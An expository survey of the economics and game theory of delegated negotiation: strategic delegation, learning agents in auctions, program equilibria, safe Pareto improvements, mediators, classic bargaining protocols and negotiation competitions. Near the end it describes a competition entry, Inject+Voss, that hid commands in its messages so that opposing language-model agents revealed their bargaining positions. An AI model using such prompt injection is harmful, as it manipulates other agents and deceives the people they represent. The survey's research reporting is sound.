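Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when both sides send a delegate. In their model, the principals are the owners of competing firms and the delegates are the managers who decide how much to produce. The owners care only about profit, but they may reward their managers for something else.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $20 a unit, and the price in dollars is 50 minus the total number of units they sell. If each manager maximises their own firm's profit, each firm sells 10 units at $30 and earns $100.

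One owner now bases the manager's pay on 0.7 of profit plus 0.3 of revenue. Only 0.7 of the cost counts against the manager's pay, so the manager acts as if a unit cost $14 and wants to sell more. The rival's manager anticipates a lower price and cuts production. The firms sell 14 and 8 units at $28, and the owner who changed the contract earns $112. If the contract put slightly more weight on revenue, so that the manager acted as if a unit cost $12.50, the owner would earn $112.50, the most possible when only one owner changes the contract.

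The other owner has the same opportunity. In equilibrium both choose the 0.7 contract. Each firm then sells 12 units at $26 apiece, and its profit falls to $72. An owner who went back to rewarding profit alone would get only $64. The table gives the first firm's profit, then the second's.

| | Second manager maximises profit | Second manager has the 0.7 contract |
|---|---|---|
| First manager maximises profit | $100, $100 | $64, $112 |
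| First manager has the 0.7 contract | $112, $64 | $72, $72 |

The gain comes entirely from the rival's reaction, so the rival has to know about the contract. If an owner secretly gave a manager the most aggressive contract, the rival would keep making 10 units. The manager would make 13.75, the price would drop to $26.25, and the owner would earn about $86 instead of $100. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers would learn each other's incentives because firms rarely change such contracts, and that every owner wants rivals to know the contract. Software instructions are easier to change. A principal can show a counterparty a prompt that calls for stubborn bargaining and replace it a minute later, and a counterparty who suspects this has no reason to yield.

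The delegate also needs some discretion. If owners knew demand exactly, they could order their managers to make 10 units, and profits of $100 each would again be an equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that owners are unsure about demand or costs and rely on managers to respond to what they find.

The result depends on the kind of competition. When firms with somewhat different products compete on price, an owner wants a manager who sets a higher price, because the rival will then raise its price too. Both owners gain from delegation and their customers pay more, whereas customers paid less in the example above. With many competitors, an owner no longer gains by distorting a manager's incentives.

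### Delegates that learn from each other

Learning software can reveal a user's instructions even if nobody publishes them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether users should be truthful when they each enter private information, such as a production cost, into an agent that then plays the same game many times against other agents.

The agents minimise regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what it would have earned by using the best single action in every round and what it did earn. If an agent made 30 over 100 auctions and the best constant bid, 0.6, would have made 50, its regret is 20, or 0.2 per auction. An agent is regret-minimising if this average approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Minimising regret may still not be the best a user can do, because the comparison holds the other agents' actions fixed, and they would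 have acted differently if the user's own agent had.

One of their examples is a duopoly like the one above. Regret-minimising agents in this game approach, on average, the equilibrium for the costs their users declared. With profits rescaled to match the earlier figures, two honest users earn 100 each, and a user who alone understates its cost earns up to 112.5. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, both understate their costs and earn 72 each. These match Fershtman and Judd's numbers, although nobody has disclosed a contract. The rival's agent learns that it does better by producing less because it observes high production round after round. The argument relies on this repetition in place of disclosure, so it does not carry over to a delegate that sells a single bicycle.

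Lying to one's own agent can leave both users better off than honesty would, or no worse off. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan, one user has an action that is best whatever the other does. That user can raise its payoff from 2 to almost 3 by making its agent favour a different action, and the other user also does better than under honesty. In a variant of matching pennies, a game of opposed interests, honest users get 1/5 and 1/3. The first can raise its payoff to 1/3 by lying alone, but when both lie as well as they can, the payoffs return to 1/5 and 1/3.

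### Auctions between learning agents

A second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, is strategyproof for people who bid for themselves. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated a long series of these auctions for identical items, with two users who told their agents what an item was worth to them and left the agents to bid. One user's value was 1 and the other's was 0.5. If both agents had bid those values, the first user's agent would have won every auction and paid 0.5 each time. It won nearly every auction, but paid only about 0.27 on average.

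The agents use a standard method called multiplicative weights. Each possible bid starts with the same weight, and the agent picks a bid at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After every auction, it works out what each bid would have earned and increases the weights of the bids that would have earned more. The agents never bid above the value their user declared.

At first both agents bid across their whole ranges, and the low-value agent sometimes wins. The high-value agent soon learns that any bid above 0.5 always wins. The rival's bid sets the price, so all such bids earn the same amount and the high-value agent keeps choosing evenly among them. The low-value agent then loses whatever it bids. Since every bid earns it zero, its weights stop changing and it never learns to bid its full value of 0.5. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, with somewhat more weight on the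 higher ones because those brought its few early wins. The average price is therefore a little over 0.25.

Both agents have minimised regret, since neither could have earned more with a different fixed bid. They have reached one of the auction's other equilibria, where the seller earns less because the loser bids too little and has nothing to gain by bidding more.

This means users can gain by lying about their values. Suppose one user values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. If both are honest, the first always loses. If the first declares a value of 1, their agent always wins at an average price of about 0.27, leaving a profit of roughly 0.13 per auction. The lie hurts the second user, who would otherwise have won, and the item no longer goes to the user who values it most.

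The user who values the item more can also gain by exaggerating. That user's agent then makes fewer losing bids at the start, so the rival's agent has fewer early wins from which to learn to bid high. Kolumbus and Nisan found that the winner should declare as high a value as possible, provided that the loser's declaration stays below a limit slightly less than twice the winner's true value. Above that limit, winning costs more than the item is worth to the winner. The loser gets nothing from any losing declaration, so has no reason to prefer one over another. The meta-game therefore has many equilibria, and Kolumbus and Nisan could not predict which one users would reach or how much the seller would earn.

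In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the agents keep learning. An agent that bids more than it needs to win overpays, so its weights shift toward lower bids. When its bids fall below 0.5, the other agent can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. Both agents' bids settle near 0.5, and the agent with the value of 1 wins at about that price. The users then face the prices that a second-price auction is supposed to produce, and each does best by telling their agent their true value. People who bid for themselves in a first-price auction have to work out how far below their values to bid, but here the agents do that for them.

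The proof for first-price auctions covers two agents that rarely make bids that have clearly done worse than others, and it assumes their behaviour settles into a stable pattern. Other regret-minimising agents can keep the price low. For example, two agents with values of 1 could both bid 0, then 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73, and repeat the cycle. They would split the wins and pay about 0.46 on average, and neither would have any regret. Each agent would have to be programmed to follow the cycle for as long as the other did.

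Selling two items at once can also bring the problem back under first-price rules. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated an auction of two advertising slots, one with twice the clicks of the other, between two users with equal values. A user does best by declaring an enormous value while the other declares about 0.54 of their true value. The seller then gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users are honest, and the users keep the rest. If both declare enormous values, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that fits the simulations well but that Kolumbus and Nisan did not derive from theory.

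In *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) later proved that the losing agent underbids in strategyproof auctions of one item generally, as long as the auction involves no chance and the winning agent learns at least as fast. If the loser learns strictly faster, it does learn to bid its true value in a second-price auction. It also learns this when values change from round to round, because it then still wins sometimes.

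Aggarwal and colleagues show that a seller can fix this by adding a small amount of chance to the auction, so that every bidder wins occasionally and honest bidding is strictly better than any other bid. The losing agent then keeps receiving useful feedback and converges on honest bidding. The drawback is that the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder. The researchers also cite experiments that found the reverse pattern with Q-learning, a different method that updates only the action the agent has just tried. Those agents colluded in first-price auctions and bid honestly in second-price ones. A user who doesn't know how the rival's agent learns therefore can't be sure whether lying would help, or which lie to tell.

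### Telling disloyalty from poor teamwork

Kolumbus and Nisan's agents do exactly what their users tell them. In practice, a bad result might also occur because a delegate pursued the wrong goal or was incompetent, or because the delegates failed to cooperate. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines a separate measure for each of these problems.

In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway and by 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one took the beach road instead, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. A passenger might also have preferred the beach road for its sea view.

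The four measures run from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares a delegate's preferences with its principal's. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences 0.
- Individual capability is the share of the available gain that a delegate obtains, given what the others do. If the other car takes the motorway, the choices are worth 3 and 2, so a car that gets 2.5 on average by choosing at random scores ½.
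- Collective alignment measures how far the delegates' preferences agree with one another.
- Collective capability measures how far the delegates get beyond the worst equilibrium toward the best joint result. Two cars that averaged 3.5, halfway between 3 and 4, would score ½.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any of the four measures can change while the other three stay the same, so a high score on one is no evidence about the rest. In some games with only one equilibrium, the principals lose nearly all the welfare they could have had, even though every delegate is perfectly loyal and competent. The main theorem sets an upper limit on that loss by adding terms for the delegates' misalignment with their principals, their individual mistakes and their failure to cooperate, plus a correction for cases where the delegates weigh the principals' interests differently than the welfare measure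 does. Because of this correction, even perfect scores for loyalty, competence and cooperation guarantee only that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

Another experiment used random games with about ten outcomes each and varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games.

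Estimating the scores for real delegates is harder. An observer can infer alignment from a sample of outcomes if they know what each outcome was worth to the delegate and to the principal. To estimate capability, the observer must know what the delegate could have achieved instead, which may never be visible, and must see the delegates act both alone and together. The model also leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of delegate, so it can be used to diagnose the cars on the motorway but not to determine whether a passenger would gain by sending a more aggressive car.

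### Delegates that can read each other

Nobody can react to a secret instruction, so one answer is to make delegates fully readable. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a meta-game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

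The two owners above, for example, face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each owner earns more with the aggressive contract ($112 instead of $100, or $72 instead of $64), yet both would rather have $100 each than $72 each. Suppose each owner submits a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, maximise profit; otherwise, be aggressive." The programs match, so each owner earns $100. An owner who submits anything else faces an aggressive rival and earns at most $72. The two copies are therefore in equilibrium, although restraint by both was not an equilibrium of the original game.

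Tennenholtz showed that such programs can support many outcomes. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises these as the outcomes in which every player gets at least what it could secure for itself. The same outcomes can arise when people meet repeatedly and punish each other for bad behaviour, but the programs need to meet only once.

Checking for identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that do this would fail to cooperate if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

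When two of these programs meet, they cooperate, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a proof therefore exists, and the programs cooperate. The 2016 paper extended the argument to programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as real programs must.

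Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Because each program sometimes skips the simulation, the chain of simulations eventually ends. With three players, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

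All this assumes complete access to the other program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the theory of proof-seeking programs by computer and then relaxes this assumption, giving each program only a probabilistic belief about its opponent. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where higher-earning strategies become more common over time.

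Duclaux and colleagues regard this partly as a danger, because the players may be cooperating against somebody else. When the two owners above cooperate, their customers pay $30 a unit instead of $26. They conclude that designers should control how much agents can find out about one another. For instance, a marketplace would want delegates to be able to verify a seller's promise to deliver, but not a rival seller's promise to keep prices high.

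The theory is hard to apply to language-model agents because reading a model's billions of numerical weights does not reveal what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) avoids this problem by having language models write their strategies as Python programs that opponents can read. The models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. But readable code is a commitment only if the other side can verify that this code alone will make the decision. The theory also assumes that the payoffs are known, whereas Ben's delegate could read every line of a program that sells the bicycle and still not know that the bicycle's gears slip.

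### Agreements that need no prediction

Even if the parties can commit perfectly, they still have to agree on which of many possible outcomes to commit to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. In the version used in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), if one driver dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if they crash, they each get −9. The drivers could avoid a crash by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway will refuse the coin toss, because daring would then bring 5, and a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to pretend to.

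In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a way around this called a safe Pareto improvement. The principals change the game their delegates play so that the delegates face the same strategic choices, but every result is at least as good for both principals. They don't have to agree on an outcome, and nobody has to predict how the delegates would have played. In the original version, the principals tell their delegates to act as if the payoffs were different.

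Sauerberg and Oesterheld have players choose tokens, which here are the words "dare" and "swerve". Each player writes down a word, both reveal their words, and a binding contract turns them into real actions and payments. In their example, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede without the contract, since swerving is always better for them. But if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the contract has the second concede and the first pay them 3 of the 8, leaving the players with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

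| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

A contract that only made crashes milder would encourage both players to dare. Here every payoff *v* becomes ½*v* + 2.5, which halves both the gain from daring and the loss from a crash. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the other player dares less than one time in six, so a player who would have dared in the first game should also dare in the second.

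That "should" is the weakest part of the argument when the players are software. The proof assumes that delegates never choose an action that is worse in every case, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, the frontier models' behaviour depended on how the task was described. A language-model agent with the same sensitivity might dare more often when the penalty for a crash is 2 than when it is 9, and the principals could then end up worse off than before. The contract must also be binding, and whoever writes it must know the payoffs well enough to do so.

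*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) avoids some of this by building the improvement into programs that read each other's code. Each program computes what the two would do by default. If the result would be wasteful, such as a crash, they replace it with one that both players prefer. Ana's and Ben's delegates could do the same after reaching a deadlock, if each could verify in advance that the other would too.

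How often such improvements exist depends on what the parties can commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens, an improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff varies between outcomes. No improvement is possible when the total is fixed, as it is once Ana and Ben are sure to trade and only the price is undecided.

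### Mediating the choice of delegates

A third party could also influence which agents people deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose such mediators in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2026 paper from the Technion in Israel. Ordinary mechanism design changes the rules under which agents interact, whereas these mediators change the meta-game, in which people choose their agents.

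In the first example, two parties send agents to negotiate a contract. Each can pay for a strong model or use a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second party uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23.

If a mediator bans the tool, the result is a new equilibrium with cheap models and payoffs of 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off and loses a tool that helped it learn what the contract was worth. A mediator that maximises total welfare can therefore make one principal better off and another worse off.

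A mediator can also influence choices more gently, by promising payments. Suppose two parties must choose between free text and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose free text, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any party that chooses free text while the other does not. Free text is then the better choice whatever the other party does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. This works only if both parties believe the mediator would keep its promise. For a fairer result, the mediator could instead toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Neither party would gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it, and each would get 4 on average.

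Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to data from bargaining between 13 language models, using each model's average results against the others as the payoffs of a meta-game in which users choose models. In the only equilibrium without a mediator, one user chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A platform that recommended particular pairs of models, and gave vouchers to users who followed the recommendation, would raise total welfare by about 30%, and the vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original welfare. These calculations assume that users choose rationally. No actual users took part, and the models are now old.

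In response to the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a mediator could stifle innovation, the paper calls for research to establish when mediation is needed. A more practical difficulty is that the mediator has to know the payoffs, which change whenever a company releases a new model. The outcome can also be sensitive to which models are allowed. In one of the paper's results, restricting both parties to Google's Gemini models would raise welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also removed the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stays on the list, there is a second equilibrium in which both parties choose it and do worse than they would have without a mediator.

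## How negotiating agents are built, and what tournaments between them show

A delegate that bargains needs a strategy, which is a program that decides what to offer, when to concede and when to accept. Builders keep each delegate's private strategy separate from the protocol, the public rules that bind both sides. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to how a player chooses each move.

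*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) adds a third component, the list of issues to settle, which can range from price alone to hundreds of contract terms. How much the strategy matters depends on the protocol. In a Vickrey auction, a delegate can do no better than bid its principal's true value, but in open haggling, the delegate with the better strategy earns more.

The main technical standards for connecting today's agents don't set rules for bargaining. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that both protocols handle the sending of messages but contain nothing to make a bargain efficient or hard to manipulate.

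### Postmen who trade letters

Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, studied the rules that rival companies might adopt for negotiations between their machines. They looked for rules under which honesty would be every machine's best strategy. Their main example comes from Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989). Two postmen start from the same post office, deliver their letters and walk back. Each cares only about how far he walks, so they may gain by swapping letters before they set out. If they cannot agree, each delivers his own letters.

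Suppose the route is a loop of eight stops, one block apart, and the post office is one of them. The first postman has letters for the stop next door and for a stop three blocks away in the other direction. The second has a letter for the stop directly opposite, four blocks away. Alone, each would walk eight blocks to deliver his letters and return. But one man could deliver everything in one eight-block round, so they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each walks four blocks on average.

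Now the first postman hides the letter for the house next door. He seems to need to walk only six blocks, so nobody can expect him to agree to walk eight. The second postman, who has to walk the full round anyway, also delivers the first postman's declared letter. The first postman then walks two blocks to deliver the hidden letter, and saves six blocks instead of four.

A postman can also gain by inventing a letter. Suppose both postmen have letters for a house two blocks from the post office and for another house one block away in the opposite direction. Alone, each would walk six blocks. If they are honest, they toss a coin for the nearer house and save three blocks each on average. But one of them could claim to have another letter for an address three blocks beyond the nearer house. The other would then have to walk eight blocks to serve that side, more than the six without an agreement,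 so the liar is certain to get the nearer house and saves four blocks.

Both lies work because there are only a few ways to divide the letters. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is a weighted lottery in which one postman delivers everything, with the odds set so that both expect to save the same distance. A postman who hides the letter for next door then has a 3/8 chance of walking the full eight blocks and a 5/8 chance of walking two, for an average of 4.25 blocks, slightly more than the four he would expect if he were honest. The postman who invents a letter has a 3/4 chance of doing all the work, and if he wins the lottery, the other postman will ask him for a letter that does not exist.

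Whether lying can pay depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Let *c*(X) be the cost of completing a set of tasks X. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three cases, each a special case of the one before:

- Costs are subadditive if *c*(X ∪ Y) ≤ *c*(X) + *c*(Y), so that combining two sets of tasks never costs extra. Letters fit this description because a postman can always finish one round and then start the other.
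- Costs are concave if *c*(Y ∪ Z) − *c*(Y) ≤ *c*(X ∪ Z) − *c*(X) whenever Y includes all of X. New tasks then add no more to a long list than to a shorter list within it. Database searches that can share intermediate results are an example.
- Costs are modular if *c*(X ∪ Y) = *c*(X) + *c*(Y) − *c*(X ∩ Y), so that the only saving comes from tasks on both lists. Faxes fit if each destination has a fixed connection charge.

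The table shows which lies can pay, assuming that a liar who is caught faces a large enough penalty.

| Tasks | Agreements that divide the tasks | Lottery for all the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Letters (subadditive) | Hiding or inventing tasks | Inventing a task that the liar can produce on demand |
| Database searches (concave) | Hiding or inventing tasks | None |
| Faxes (modular) | Hiding tasks | None |

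The lottery does not fully protect the postmen, because one who claims a letter he doesn't have can write it if asked to show it. He might address it to a house that he already passes on his own round but that would require a detour on the combined round. This makes taking on the other man's letters seem to add more to his walk than it does. The lie doesn't work when the cost function is concave.

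These results also assume that the postmen can check whether promises are kept, and that they care only about the average distance they travel. But a principal with only one free hour might prefer a fixed share of the work to a gamble between doing all of it and doing none.

### Who should give way

Zlotkin and Rosenschein used the monotonic concession protocol for such bargaining. In each round, both delegates make an offer at the same time. After the first round, each must either repeat its last offer or concede by offering the other more. They reach a deal when one delegate offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail.

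The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in 1930 for who should concede. Each side calculates its willingness to risk a breakdown:

Risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other side's offer) / utility of own offer

The side with the lower figure concedes, by just enough that the other side must concede next. If the figures are equal, both concede.

Suppose Ana would sell her bicycle for as little as $200 but asks for $290, and Ben would pay up to $300 but offers $230. Accepting Ben's offer would cut Ana's gain from $90 to $30, so her risk is 60/90, or 0.67. If she stands firm and the chance that Ben does too is *p*, she gets (1 − *p*) × 90 on average, which is better than a certain $30 as long as *p* is below 0.67. Accepting Ana's price would cut Ben's gain from $70 to $10, so his risk is 60/70, or 0.86. Ben has less to lose if the talks break down, so he holds firm and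 Ana has to lower her price to just under $270.

The rule leads to a well-known solution, the price at which the product of the two gains is highest. At $290 the product is 90 × 10 = 900, and at $230 it is 30 × 70 = 2,100. A little algebra shows that the side whose offer has the smaller product always has the lower risk. Each concession therefore raises that side's product above the other's, until the two sides meet at the highest product. In this example, they meet at $250, where each gains $50 and the product is 2,500.

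The mathematician John Nash had reached the same outcome using a different argument. He listed conditions for a fair bargain, such as that it should treat identical parties identically and should not change if one side counts in cents instead of dollars. He then proved that only the outcome with the largest product satisfies them all. Harsanyi (1956) connected the two theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*.

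Zeuthen's rule has a flaw when there are few possible deals. Suppose two postmen each have a letter for the same house, and each proposes that the other deliver both. Their risks are equal, so both should concede, and they toss a coin. But a postman who expects the other to follow the rule does better to repeat his first offer, because the other will then make the trip. If both think this way, the talks fail, as in the game of Chicken. Zlotkin and Rosenschein fixed the rule by having each side choose at random whether to concede in such a final round. This makes the strategy an equilibrium, but the talks occasionally fail. If the protocol allows weighted lotteries, the original rule is already an equilibrium.

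A more serious problem is that each side needs to know what the offers are worth to the other, and delegates rarely know each other's limits. When limits are private, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no protocol can secure every worthwhile sale without a subsidy.

### Conceding by the clock

In *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings built strategies for agents that cannot see each other's preferences. They were working on software for British Telecom, where preparing a quote for a customer's network involved the sales, design, legal and surveying departments, as well as outside firms that checked the customer's credit. Each department and firm would have an agent to negotiate matters such as price, deadlines and penalties. Some of these agents had hard deadlines.

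Some negotiating agents combine simple rules called tactics, such as conceding as time runs out, conceding as resources run low, or imitating the other side's concessions. An agent gives each tactic a weight and can change the weights during the talks, for instance to rely more on the time-based tactic as the deadline approaches.

The time-based tactic is the easiest to write down. In a simple version that TU Delft, a Dutch university, uses in its negotiation software, a buyer's offer at time *t* is

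offer = opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × *t*^(1/*e*)

where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and *e* sets the speed of concession. Take a buyer who opens at $60 and has a limit of $100. With *e* = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so at half time the buyer has covered a quarter of the distance and offers $70. With *e* = 2, the exponent is ½, and the offer at half time is about $88. Both buyers reach $100 at the deadline.

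Suppose the seller starts at $120 and comes down at a steady rate to a limit of $80. The slow buyer pays about $87 but reaches a deal only after 82% of the time has passed, while the fast buyer pays about $93 and reaches one after 68%. If the seller leaves for another appointment at 75%, the slow buyer gets no deal, although any price between $80 and $100 would have suited both sides.

The best curve therefore depends on the opponent's patience and limit. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* describes a later method for computing the sequence of offers with the highest expected payoff, given the agent's beliefs about its opponent. An agent also needs a rule for accepting offers, such as accepting any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* compares many such rules across different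 bidding strategies and proposes new rules that did better.

### Finding trades across several issues

When there is more to settle than the price, both sides can often gain by trading one issue for another. Faratin and colleagues score a possible contract *x* as

V(*x*) = Σⱼ wⱼVⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

where Vⱼ rates the terms on issue *j* from 0 to 1, and the weights wⱼ, which add up to 1, show how much each issue matters.

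Suppose Ana and Ben still have to settle the price and the day of collection. Ana is moving house, so she gives the day a weight of 0.7 and the price 0.3. Ben gives the day 0.2 and the price 0.8. If they split the difference on both issues, each scores 0.5. If Ben gets his preferred price and Ana her preferred day, he scores 0.8 and she scores 0.7.

To find this trade, each delegate has to estimate the other's weights, mainly from the other's offers. Jennings and colleagues explain that a flat refusal reveals little about what was wrong with a proposal, whereas a counter-offer points to terms the other side would accept. A common method is to count how often the opponent changes each term. If Ben's delegate keeps proposing different days but hardly changes the price, Ana's delegate can infer that price matters more to him. Among the contracts that are equally good for Ana, it can then propose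 the one Ben seems likely to value most.

Such inferences can be wrong, and an opponent can exploit them. Ben's delegate might insist on a Monday collection that Ben doesn't care about, then give it up in return for a lower price. Even without deception, an agent that doesn't know the other side's scores cannot be sure of finding the best trade. As Faratin and colleagues put it, "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function". Their agents therefore aim for deals that are good for themselves and acceptable to the other side.

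Negotiating parties sometimes discover that they want the same thing. Faratin and colleagues retell a case in which a police union and a city hall realised during talks that both wanted the police commissioner fired. They quickly agreed on that and could return to the issues that divided them.

All these methods treat the parties' preferences as fixed. But people also argue when they negotiate, and an argument can change what the other side wants. Jennings and colleagues give the example of a car salesman who persuades a buyer that security matters more than speed. In 2001 most negotiating programs could exchange only offers, but language models can also exchange arguments.

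### Two competitions

Researchers have held the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. Entrants submit programs that negotiate with one another on a platform called GENIUS. In the classic form, the organisers fix the issues and give each side a private additive scoring function, as described above. The competition gave the field its first widely shared way to compare strategies.

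A tournament ranking can depend heavily on the test scenarios. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dave de Jonge tested a very simple strategy called MiCRO against the strongest agents from four editions of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). MiCRO ranks all possible deals by its own score and moves down the list only when its opponent has also made new offers. It doesn't model its opponent or learn, yet it did better than the ANAC agents because it suited the regular structure of the competition's scenarios. Success in the classic ANAC scenarios is therefore weak evidence that elaborate opponent modelling is useful, though such modelling may still help in messier negotiations.

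*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, led by researchers at MIT, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries built negotiating agents by writing prompts instead of programs. Every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the prompts and from chance. Entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp, then saw how their prompts did in an unfamiliar scenario, and had five days to revise them for the final.

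In the final, each agent met every other agent in three scenarios, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where only the price was at stake. In the others, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate, and both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. The organisers measured how much value an agent won for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the other side's agent reported being, and how many turns the deal took.

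Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals. In the scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points and created more value on average. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less than colder ones, so warmth seems to have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, but the two sides together created less value.

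Vaccaro and colleagues compare this with Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, in which "nice" programs did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is loose, because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent many times and could reward or punish it, whereas these agents had no memory of earlier encounters. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, and the researchers adjusted only for dominance.

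An agent's ranking can depend heavily on how the tournament is scored. Inject+Voss won the most value for itself but missed the overall prize because its opponents' satisfaction scores put it in the bottom 4%. It used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them, to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question taken from a popular negotiation manual.

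The overall winner planned before it spoke. Its prompt told the model to work through its goals, its acceptable prices, the other side's likely priorities and possible tactics, and to keep this analysis from the opponent. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it won and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

For a principal who cares only about money, Inject+Voss would have been the better choice, at least until opponents learned to block its trick. Whether satisfaction should count depends on whether the parties will deal again and whether the counterpart is a person. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents. Their satisfaction ratings correlated at 0.54 with those given by other agents, so an agent that pleases other agents tends to please people too, but with many exceptions.

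### What a ranking measures

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested how far a strategy's success against one field of rivals carries over to another. They built nine kinds of agent, some with hand-written rules and others that had learned by imitation or by trial and error, and had all of them negotiate freight prices at once as both shippers and carriers. Each pair had twelve turns. A matching procedure then chose which of the agreed deals would go ahead, so an agent could negotiate a good price and still lose the business to a rival.

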